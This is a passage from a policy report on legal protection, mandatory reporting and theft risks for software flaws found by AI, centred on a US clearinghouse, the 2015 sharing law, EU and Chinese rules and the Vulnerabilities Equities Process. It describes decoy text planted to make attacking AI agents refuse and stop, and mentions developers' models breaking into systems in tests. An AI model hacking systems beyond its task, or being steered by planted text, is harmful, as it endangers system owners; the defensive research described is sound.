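It is unclear whether Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute counts as a private body or an arm of the government, because a private university runs it with federal money. If it is a private body, the developer is protected from lawsuits when it submits the report, because the Act separately shields sharing between private bodies. The bars on public release and regulatory use take effect when the Institute passes the report to an agency, but the developer could lose its legal privilege when it submits the report to the Institute. If the Institute is an arm of the government, the developer has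 to show that it used an approved route. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a submission through the university qualifies as sharing with the federal government.

CISA's new VINCE-NT platform reduces this uncertainty. Because CISA hosts it, a report that a developer enters there probably counts as a web-form submission to CISA and gets full protection. The move away from the university therefore strengthened reporters' legal position, but the status of Gold Eagle's own intake platform is still unclear.

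The government could fix this without new legislation. It could state publicly that Gold Eagle is part of the Homeland Security process the Act describes. Alternatively, the U.S. Code lets the president name another department to run a second approved process, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. That department could be Treasury, but the law rules out the Department of Defense and the NSA.

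The approved route has a serious drawback for flaws that must stay secret. Homeland Security must automatically pass indicators it receives through its real-time process to six other bodies: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials can delay this only if the heads of all seven agree. The rule makes sense for an attacker's internet address, which is useful for a few hours and harmless if it leaks. But it also means that people in six more organisations learn of a software flaw before the maintainer has written a fix. If the government confirms that Gold Eagle is part of this process, it should also agree on an exception for flaws under embargo.

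#### May a regulator use it?

Federal and state regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on what a company shared under the Act. This partly addresses banks' worry about reporting to a Treasury programme. But the bar protects a company's "lawful activities", and a regulator could argue that the conduct it is investigating was unlawful. For example, if a developer told customers that its product was safe when it knew it wasn't, the FTC might call that deception and say the bar did not apply.

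The bar also applies only to the report, and the facts in it usually exist elsewhere. The FTC could demand the developer's emails and test records, as it has done with Anthropic and OpenAI, without seeing what the developer sent to Gold Eagle. Sharing under the Act does not satisfy any separate duty to report, so a bank may still have to tell its supervisor about the same problem.

Prosecutors can use shared information more freely than regulators can. The U.S. Code allows officials to use it to investigate several kinds of crime, including those in section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main law against hacking. This hardly matters for most reports of software flaws, but it matters more to a developer whose own model has broken into somebody's systems, as happened in the Anthropic and OpenAI tests. A prosecution would be difficult because the hacking law generally requires intent,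 but a cautious lawyer would still want to clarify the risk before the company sent its logs.

### Two other protections

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, based on a 2002 law with no expiry date, gives companies another way to submit sensitive information. A company asks for protection when it submits information about the security of essential services, and CISA checks that the submission qualifies. If it does, officials may not release it to the public or use it for regulation, and other parties generally cannot use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

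This would suit a water company that reports a flaw in its pump controllers, but it would be less suitable for an AI developer with a thousand findings, because each one has to relate to critical infrastructure and CISA has to validate the submission. A flaw in an encryption library that power companies use probably qualifies, but a flaw in a video game does not. The protection does not apply to the same information if the government obtains it independently. K&L Gates advises companies to consider the programme separately from the 2015 Act, which seems sensible while the Act keeps coming close to expiring.

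People who find vulnerabilities need legal protection too. Under a Justice Department policy revised in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to bring hacking charges against good-faith security researchers. This matters to a researcher who tests a company's live website and reaches data they had no permission to see. Someone who studies open-source code on their own computer, as Anthropic did with wolfSSL, hardly needs it.

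The policy is useful, but it is guidance for prosecutors rather than law, and any administration can change it. A company can still sue the researcher, and states can bring charges under their own laws. The policy also covers only research carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. A developer that let an AI agent test live systems without close supervision might struggle to meet that condition.

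### A law that keeps expiring

The Act had a ten-year life and first expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. On 12 November, the bill that ended the shutdown restored it until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It then lapsed again for a few days, until early February (Center for a New American Security, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). Congress extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December through a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

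The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained during the first lapse that the Act still protected information companies had shared before it expired. But coordinated disclosure can take months. If a developer reports a flaw on 10 December and the Act lapses before the developer sends a better proof on the 14th, only the first message may be protected.

Section 1706 of the defence policy bill that the House has passed is the best chance of a lasting renewal. It would extend the Act through 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. It would also require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time and to offer technical help to organisations that use it. On 1 November, 35 business associations, including groups representing banks, hospitals and water utilities, urged congressional leaders to keep the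 section, MeriTalk reports.

Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked every long-term extension. He says he would support renewal if the Senate adopted his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Paul is angry about the agency's contacts with social media companies under President Biden, which have little to do with the Act's protections for sharing threat information.

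The defence bill offers a way round Paul's committee, but it may not pass. In July a Senate motion to begin debate won by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, after Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. By early December some lawmakers feared that the bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first formal step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the negotiators had not released a text, and that Thune said it would have to appear that weekend to meet the deadline.

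If the defence bill fails or negotiators drop section 1706, the Act will probably need another short extension. The White House has suggested funding the government until 31 March, while the senior Democrat on the House spending committee prefers February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A longer renewal should be easier to pass after that, because Democrats won control of the Senate in November and Paul will lose his chairmanship in January. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension.

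### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He credited CISA's relationships with companies, though he still wanted the law renewed for ten years. Some people had expected sharing to collapse. Before the lapse, Tony Monell, a former adviser at the Department of Defense, predicted that it would "almost cease to exist overnight", according to Baker McKenzie's *CISA liability protections terminate*.

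Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, gave a different account eight days after the Act expired. He said companies were already sharing less and lawyers were "slowly being reinserted" into the process. Before 2015, he said, industry groups often spent months, and sometimes years, negotiating antitrust and privacy terms. Afterwards most agreements took days, Inside Cybersecurity reports. A Baker McKenzie lawyer likewise said in Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* that the lapse had got the attention of companies' legal teams.

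These accounts are compatible, because lawyers can slow down new arrangements while old ones continue. MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo experts warn* reports that Halcyon, a ransomware defence specialist, said it would keep sharing as if the Act were still in force because it expected a renewal. Peters had also introduced a bill that would have retroactively protected sharing during the gap. The lapse therefore tested what companies do when they expect protection to return, and they might behave differently if Congress let the Act lapse permanently.

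The most specific claims of harm come from an opinion piece in CyberScoop, which reports that some industry warning centres were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late. It links the lapse to a 12 per cent rise in ransomware activity at healthcare networks. The delays are plausible, but the ransomware figure is poor evidence because such attacks rise and fall for many reasons and the lapse had lasted only weeks.

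Daniel's assessment a year later is more useful because he could look back over both lapses. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This matters more to Gold Eagle than to established networks, because the clearinghouse needs AI developers, software makers and small utilities that may never have sent the government a report and have no existing habits or agreements to rely on. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, a problem he attributed to cuts in staff and money and one that renewing the Act would not solve.

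### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some reporting mandatory, so the decision no longer rests with a company's lawyers. Since 11 September 2026, anyone who sells software or connected devices in the EU has had to report a flaw in their product once they learn that attackers are using it. The duty applies to American companies that sell there and to products that were already on sale. Services that run entirely over the web generally fall outside the law, so it covers a phone app more clearly than a chatbot's website.

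The company files through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three steps:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, it sends an early warning that names the product and, where relevant, the countries where it is sold.
2. Within 72 hours, it gives general information about the flaw and the attack, and describes any fix or protection that users can apply.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and effects and on the remedy.

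Companies must report severe security incidents that affect a product by the same first two deadlines, then submit a final report within a month of the second. They must also tell affected users. Companies that seriously breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the smallest companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

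Each report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. In 2023, security experts objected to an early draft of the law because it would have disclosed unpatched flaws to dozens of government bodies within a day. The final version lets the national team delay passing on a report if sharing it more widely would be dangerous. In exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

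The duty would not have applied to the wolfSSL flaw, because nobody was known to be attacking it. Attackers did use the PHP flaws, against Check Point's security devices. If Check Point sells those devices in the EU, it had 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send a warning. The law exempts people who develop open-source software outside any business, such as the volunteers who write PHP. Foundations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines.

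The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it gets patches to users faster. Its effect on AI findings should grow from December 2027, when the rest of the law takes effect. Companies that find a flaw in a component of their product, including an open-source one, will then have to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix they have written. Overloaded maintainers would receive more reports, but more of them should come with a patch.

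### The American rule on incidents

The United States also has a compulsory scheme, but it covers attacks on essential services rather than flaws in products. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain organisations to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24, but only once a final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations, and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

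The Congressional Research Service contrasts the two American laws by the direction information travels. The 2015 Act lets companies and agencies warn each other continually, ideally in time to prevent an attack, while under the 2022 law companies send the government occasional reports about attacks that have already happened. A bank that finds a flaw before anyone uses it would have nothing to file under the 2022 law.

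The newer law could still help the clearinghouse. If a hospital reports that intruders entered through an unknown flaw in its scheduling system, CISA can open a disclosure case and tell the software's maker that the flaw is urgent. The law exempts reports from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use them. The U.S. Code gives voluntary incident reports the same protections, so a company such as Hugging Face could have a protected way to report a break-in even if the 2015 Act expired.

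### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in their product within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is ready unless the maker and the authorities agree. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

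The ministry soon showed that it expected firms to report flaws to it first. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found the critical flaw in Log4j and privately reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software, following the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. The next month, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

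There is good evidence that the reports reach China's intelligence services. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used Chinese government documents to trace where companies' reports go. The ministry shares them with China's national emergency response centre. The centre then shares flaws with partners including a branch of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and a security company with past links to military hackers.

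Evidence that spies use those particular flaws is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought this probably reflected the rule's first full year. But the hackers could have found or bought the flaws elsewhere, and no public case traces a flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a national database run by the Ministry of State Security usually published flaws quickly but was slow to publish some that were useful for hacking. Together, these findings make it likely that the ministry examines reports for flaws it can use, though nobody outside China knows how often.

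The rule also affects embargoes that begin outside China. If a coordinator gives product makers a patch a week before its public release, one of them may be a Chinese company whose router contains the vulnerable code. If that company follows the rule, the Chinese government will know about the flaw at least five days before the public does. Microsoft's 2025 limits on what it tells partners in China address the same problem.

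### What compulsion adds, and what it costs

| | 2015 Sharing Act | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US incident law of 2022 | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes, once the final rule takes effect | Yes |
| What companies report | Threats, flaws and defences | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | Serious incidents and ransom payments | All flaws in their products |
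| First deadline | None | 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | 48 hours |
| Who receives it | CISA, other agencies or other companies | A national response team and ENISA | CISA | The industry ministry |

A legal duty to report covers companies that would never volunteer. A router maker with no interest in working with governments still has to report an attack on its product in Europe, whereas Gold Eagle will receive a report only if the company chooses to send one. But Europe's duty doesn't cover most of the flaws that AI finds. Of the thousands that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, it would cover only those that attackers were known to be using, and only a rule as broad as China's would cover the rest.

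A 48-hour reporting rule would be a poor fit for AI searches for flaws. A browser maker that found as many flaws as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview would have to report most of them before it had a patch, which would take engineers' time away from fixing the browser. A duty that begins when a company learns of a flaw also gives it a reason not to look. AI has made looking easy enough that this would be a real loss.

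Each voluntary report is also likely to be more useful, because a company that wants help has reason to include a working proof of the flaw and answer questions, while one that wants to avoid a fine has reason to send only what the form requires. The EU's three reporting steps partly address this by requiring a bare warning first and the details later. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even a bare warning is valuable, because operators can disconnect the product before anyone fully understands the flaw.

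The risk from collecting reports depends mostly on whether attackers already know the flaws. Someone who stole Europe's reports would learn about flaws that at least one attacker was already using, which could still do damage because other attackers might start using them too. Someone who stole a Chinese-style collection would also learn about flaws that nobody had ever used, and which products contain them. Gold Eagle is voluntary, but it collects the same dangerous kind of information as a Chinese-style system.

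The United States should therefore keep reports of unexploited flaws voluntary, with permanent legal protection that clearly covers Gold Eagle and companies' search plans. A duty to report is easier to justify for flaws already under attack, because a day's delay can do more harm once attacks have begun and secrecy offers less protection. Congress may not need to create that duty for large software makers, because those that sell in Europe already have to write such reports. They could send CISA a copy within minutes, but from 12 December the 2015 Act will protect that copy only if Congress has renewed the Act.

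## Protecting the reports from theft and from offensive use

A company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle has to trust the government to guard the report and not to use the flaw. Foreign spies or criminals might steal the report, and the government's own hackers might use the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

### What a thief would gain

In Luta Security's post, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". In *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), Leah Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, also expect Gold Eagle to become a high-value target.

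Attackers with good AI models can now find many flaws themselves, so a stolen collection of reports is less valuable than it once was. At the $1,280 OpenAI spent on each Linux flaw, finding 5,000 would cost about $6.4 million, which a large state can easily afford. But the clearinghouse also ranks flaws by importance. Attackers have used only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A thief who took Gold Eagle's rankings along with its reports could skip most of the flaws that are useless to attackers. The case files would also show when each patch was due, and therefore which flaws to use first.

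### The Mozilla theft

Mozilla tracks bugs in Firefox and its other products in Bugzilla, a mostly public system in which only trusted users can see reports of security flaws. One of those users had the same password on another website, and an attacker used it to log in to Bugzilla after a breach at that site revealed it. The attacker had access from at least September 2014, and possibly a year earlier, according to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015).

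The attacker opened 185 of Mozilla's restricted reports. Of these, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to security and 22 described minor flaws. The other 53 described severe flaws, but Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of them. The remaining ten stayed unpatched for between a few days and 335 days after the attacker read about them. Mozilla (2015) believes that the attacker used one of the ten against Firefox users. That attack collected private data from people who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had used the other nine.

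The damage was limited mainly because Mozilla had fixed most of its own flaws quickly. Only 19 per cent of the severe flaws were still unpatched when the attacker read about them. In Anthropic's November figures, 88 per cent of the flaws it had reported to maintainers were unpatched. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's total includes less severe flaws and unchecked reports. But a clearinghouse, like Anthropic, collects reports of flaws in software it cannot fix itself, so its share of unpatched flaws would probably be closer to Anthropic's than to Mozilla's.

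### CISA's exposed keys

A contractor copied CISA's code for building cloud systems, and the accompanying passwords and keys, to a personal account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The copy was public for almost six months. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), its 844 MB of data included administrator keys to three servers in Amazon's government cloud and a list of unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian reported the leak to CISA in May 2026.

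GitGuardian found the copy on 14 May and got it taken down within 26 hours. CISA then took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys. Until it did, anyone who had already downloaded them could have tried to use them. CISA blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. It also had no written plan for a leak on GitHub and had to draft one during the emergency.

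CISA found from its logs that nobody had used the keys outside its own systems, and it found no exposure of customer or mission data. Afterwards it restricted uploads to public sites, replaced every credential in the systems the contractor had administered, and began improving its monitoring for keys left in its code.

Nothing in CISA's account suggests that the leak exposed any flaw reports, and it happened before CISA began to host VINCE-NT. But that platform's safety now depends on how well CISA controls its keys, contractors and cloud accounts, and those controls failed in May.

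### Ways to limit a theft

Moussouris and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies both recommend a "zero trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even from users who have already logged in, and gives each user only the access they need. This is sound advice for any sensitive system, but a clearinghouse also has to decide how much to store and who can read it.

The clearinghouse could leave the details of each flaw with the maintainer and keep only an index listing the product, the severity, the person to contact and the deadline. To prove later what a report contained, it could also keep a digital fingerprint of the kind Anthropic publishes, which Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* calls a hash commitment. The finder adds a long random number to the report before hashing it, so the resulting code reveals nothing useful about the flaw.

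An index makes duplicates much harder to find, because two people who describe the same flaw in different words will produce unrelated codes. Listing the file and function that contain each flaw would help analysts match reports, but a thief could use the list to decide where to point an AI model, so even an index needs strong protection.

Another option is to keep the full reports but encrypt each one so that only named people can open it. Software encrypts the report with a random key, then encrypts a copy of that key for each recipient. A thief who copied the database could not read the reports, and one who logged in as a real user, as Mozilla's did, would get only the reports addressed to that user. But Gold Eagle's sorting software has to read reports to check and merge them. It could open each one on an isolated machine and erase the machine afterwards, but an attacker who took over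 the software could still read every new report as it arrived.

Dividing cases among analysts reduces what one stolen account can reveal. Suppose 20 analysts handle 4,000 open cases, and each account has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If every analyst can open every case, the chance that all 4,000 are exposed is 18 per cent, and an average of about 730 are exposed a year. If each analyst can open only their own 200, the average falls to 40. But analysts then can't spot duplicates in each other's cases. Administrator accounts also tend to bypass such divisions, and some of the keys exposed on GitHub were administrator keys.

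Deleting reports after the patch is out does not protect the most dangerous ones, which are those with no patch. Analysts also need old reports to recognise duplicates, and federal agencies may destroy records only under rules the National Archives has approved. Moving old reports to an archive with no network connection would be nearly as safe as deleting them and would keep them available.

The clearinghouse could reduce the risk more by keeping fewer unpatched flaws online. In the earlier staffing example, 4,200 real flaws arrived each month, so the online system would hold 12,600 at any time if each stayed there for three months. It would hold 1,260 if the clearinghouse sent the nine-tenths that need no coordination straight to the software's maintainers and moved its own copies of those reports offline.

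Logs help after a theft. Mozilla used them to list exactly which reports the attacker had read, but they did not stop the attacker from reading reports for most of a year. To get an earlier warning, the clearinghouse could plant fake reports that nobody has a reason to open and raise an alarm when somebody opens one.

SANS (2026), a security training organisation, describes a version of this trap designed for AI attackers. The security company Tracebit hid text in decoy data that asks for something AI models normally refuse to provide, so an AI agent that reads it tends to stop working. In Tracebit's tests on several leading models, the agents gained full administrator control in 57 per cent of attempts without the decoys and 5 per cent with them. Attackers will probably find ways round the decoys. The decoys could also stop Gold Eagle's own AI from sorting reports, unless the software had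 a list of decoys to skip, which thieves would also want to steal.

### How the government decides which flaws to keep

Since 2010 American agencies have been supposed to use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep for spying, criminal investigations and military operations. The government did not reveal that the process existed until 2014, when it denied a report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for years.

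The board that makes these decisions includes the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the Departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. The charter the government published in 2017 also lists the Treasury and makes the NSA the secretariat. All three departments that run Gold Eagle therefore have a say in which flaws the government keeps.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure:

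1. An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat has one working day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven working days to do so.
5. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again a year later, or within one working day of learning that someone else is using it.

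The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

Under the 2017 charter, board members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a patch would help. They weigh this against the flaw's value to spies or the police and whether there is another way to get the same information. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with allies. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risk reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to work out how many medical devices and bank machines contain a particular piece of its code.

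Flaws are exempt from review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares them under a similar understanding. Agencies only have to tell the board about these flaws and count them. The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds because it covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have. Zero Day explains that a seller asks for such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers.

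#### What the published figures show

For years the US government said only that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. The first actual count appears in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had withheld the other ten in earlier years.

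The page does not give the number of flaws the board kept. If the 90 per cent claim held for new flaws that year, 29 disclosures would mean it kept about three. At that rate, the board would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released that year. That is possible, but the board may also have kept more than 10 per cent in some years.

Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires an annual classified report to the congressional intelligence committees stating how many flaws were submitted and how many were disclosed. An unclassified appendix must also state how many of the disclosed flaws are known to have been patched, a figure the intelligence agencies say they do not collect. Zero Day reports that by early 2025 the agencies had published an appendix for only one year, although the requirement dates from 2018. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who released that appendix,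 said the public still cannot tell how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them.

The procedure is policy rather than law, so any administration can change it as long as it notifies the intelligence committees. Agencies have also ignored it. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process under President Obama, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the vulnerabilities it held, and not in the way the charter required.

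### Whether any rule protects flaws sent to Gold Eagle

No public rule clearly stops the government from using a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. Executive Order 14409 has the Treasury consult the NSA on the clearinghouse but sets no limits on what any agency may do with the flaws. The order does call for appropriate limits on use and protection against insiders when a developer lends the government an unreleased AI model. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggested that confidentiality rules for Gold Eagle might come from contracts with participants or from a later policy, but the government had not published either by early December.

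CISA has made clear promises for other programmes. When it drafted a rule requiring federal agencies to accept reports about their own systems, CISA (2019) described one principle as "Defense, not offense". The final version, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), forbids agencies to send the reports they receive to the equities process "or any similar process". CISA also promised not to send any flaw that it receives or helps to coordinate under the directive, which can include a flaw in commercial software found in an agency's system. CISA has made a similar promise about its general disclosure programme. That promise may cover Gold Eagle's reports once they have a case in VINCE-NT, but it is less clear that it covers Gold Eagle's own intake system, and CISA cannot make promises for the Treasury or the NSA.

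Even if the promise covers every report, exempting a flaw from the equities process does not forbid anyone to use it. CISA's legal reasoning is that the process does not apply to flaws people report to get them fixed. The exemption prevents the board from voting to keep such a flaw secret, but an official who had read the report could still pass the details to a hacking team to use while the maintainer worked on the patch.

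The 2015 Sharing Act comes closer to banning offensive use. It allows agencies to use shared information only for listed purposes, chiefly to protect computer systems, prevent serious physical or economic harm, and deal with certain crimes. The list does not include breaking into a foreign ministry to read its email. But officials could argue that it covers an operation against terrorists, or that disabling a hostile hacker's server protects American systems. The limit also applies only to information that companies share under the Act, which may soon expire.

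The largest gap concerns flaws that Gold Eagle's own staff find with AI models. These would seem to belong in the equities process, which covers flaws that the government or its contractors find. If a company reports a flaw and the government does nothing, the company can tell the maintainer or publish it. But if Gold Eagle finds the flaw, there may be nobody outside the government who knows it exists.

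The equities process would also be too slow for these flaws. Even when every agency agrees, its time limits allow about 13 working days to pass before the maintainer is told. The wolfSSL maintainers wrote and released their patch in 13 calendar days. The board disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while one AI search of Linux found 948 in days.

### Should the government keep any flaws?

Daniel defended the practice in 2014 by arguing that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American secrets. The argument is strongest for a flaw in equipment that few Americans use, such as a radio system made for a foreign army, because a patch would protect almost nobody at home. Other countries would also keep the flaws they know about secret, even if the United States disclosed all of its own.

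One objection is that agencies cannot always protect the information and tools they stockpile. A CIA employee stole at least 180 gigabytes of information and gave it to WikiLeaks, and Security Magazine reports that the agency's own review found lax security. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool for attacking Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. North Korean hackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

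Another objection is that somebody else may find the same flaw, and AI makes this more likely. Attackers used an average of 11 previously unknown flaws a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, according to Google's figures. The security company Xint says in *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (Federal News Network, 2026) that its team reproduced flaws Mythos had found in two open-source programs and discovered 12 more in the same code. Xint has an interest in this market, and it is easier to reproduce a flaw when you know it exists, but the 12 new ones are harder to dismiss. The tools are spreading too. A researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find new flaws, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

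This is a serious problem for a board that reviews its decisions once a year. The table applies the earlier embargo model to a retained flaw and ignores leaks. The first row uses the rate from the RAND study, and the other two use the assumed rates from the embargo examples.

| Daily chance that someone else finds the flaw | Chance that it is still secret after a year | Longest wait that leaves a 90% chance of secrecy |
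|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 (RAND, 2017) | 94% | About 22 months |
| 0.002 | 48% | 53 days |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | 5 days |

An annual review made sense at the RAND rate. At the highest rate, someone else would know about almost every flaw long before the board reviewed it again. The board is supposed to act within a day if it learns that others are using a flaw, but it may not find out, because skilled attackers try not to be noticed.

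AI also makes it easier for an agency to replace a flaw it gives up, which is a reason to disclose more. But agencies might instead keep a larger stock, because each flaw lasts for less time. Jason Healey of Columbia University, a former strategist for CISA, told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. Daniel now argues, in *After the Flood* (2026), that the growing number of AI-found flaws demands a different process for keeping them.

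The case for using flaws that companies report is much weaker than the case for using flaws that spies find themselves. The finder already knows about the flaw, the maintainer is usually working on a patch, and the finder's disclosure deadline may be only weeks away, so an agency could use the flaw only briefly. If companies found out, many would stop reporting. The government would also find it harder to object to China's rule, which sends companies' reports to an intelligence service.

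### Which safeguards would work

The Treasury, CISA and the NSA could improve protection most quickly by publishing a joint promise modelled on the 2020 directive. It should cover flaws that Gold Eagle finds as well as those it receives, and ban both their offensive use and their referral to the equities process. The agencies could do this without Congress, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

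A ban in law would last longer and would give companies' lawyers something firmer to rely on. It would be hard to apply to flaws that the NSA already knew about when someone reported them. If the ban covered those flaws, anyone could disable an NSA tool by reporting the flaw behind it, and the agency would strongly resist that. If the ban exempted them, the NSA could claim to have already known about any flaw it wanted to use. Hash commitments could settle this. The NSA would give an outside auditor a dated code for each flaw it found, and could later prove that it had found the flaw first without showing the auditor its whole collection in advance.

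The ban would also have to let the NSA help. The agency's analysts may know that a foreign group is attacking a certain product, which would change how urgently Gold Eagle treats a flaw in it. The NSA could send such warnings to the clearinghouse without receiving reports of unpatched flaws in return. Analysts with questions about a particular flaw could ask NSA staff posted to the clearinghouse, who would be forbidden to pass its reports back to the agency.

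A default deadline would be the most useful protection for flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself. Staff might have seven days from confirming a flaw to tell the maintainer, unless a named senior official approved a delay in writing. Officials would then have to act to keep a flaw secret, rather than leave it in a queue. The deadline would not stop anyone from using the flaw before the patch was ready, so the ban would still be necessary.

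An auditor would need to compare Gold Eagle's reports with the flaws that intelligence agencies use, which are among the government's most closely guarded secrets. An inspector general with the right clearances could do this and report to Congress. Companies would have to accept the verdict without seeing the evidence, but that is still better than taking the word of the agencies that would benefit from breaking the rule. The auditor should work inside the agencies' secure offices and take no copies, because a combined list would be more useful to a thief than either set of flaws alone.

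Publishing counts is the easiest safeguard to set up and the easiest to evade. Gold Eagle could report how many flaws it had received and found, how many it had passed to maintainers within the deadline, and how many delays officials had approved. A growing number of delays would be a warning. But someone could secretly copy a report for a hacking team without changing the counts, and only an auditor with access to the logs would have much chance of finding out.

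## Measuring results, and the record of earlier programmes

Published counts would help show whether Gold Eagle's staff follow their own rules, but not whether people get patches sooner or suffer fewer attacks. The US government has encouraged companies to share security information since the 1990s, and auditors have examined one of the resulting programmes closely. Their findings explain fairly well why participants left, but contain almost nothing about whether sharing prevented break-ins.

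### Two models of why firms share

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each try to minimise the sum of their spending on data security and their expected loss from a break-in. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other, and sharing costs the first firm nothing. The model assumes that a break-in at one firm neither helps nor harms the other, so it leaves out any wish to see a competitor suffer.

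In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects the receiver as well as a dollar of its own spending. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the firms would spend alone, and θ₁ and θ₂ the fractions of their knowledge that they share. Firm 1 then spends:

(x₁ − θ₂x₂) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

If two firms would each spend $10 million alone and each shares half, each now spends (10 − 5) / (1 − 0.25), or $6.67 million. Each also gets $3.33 million worth of protection from the other, so both are as safe as before for a third less money.

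But if firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 carries on, firm 2 has to go back to spending $10 million. Firm 1 gets half the benefit of that and needs to spend only $5 million, which is $1.67 million less than under the agreement. Firm 2 gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms free to choose will share nothing unless something else rewards them for it. They suggest subsidies tied to how much a firm shares, or government-subsidised insurance.

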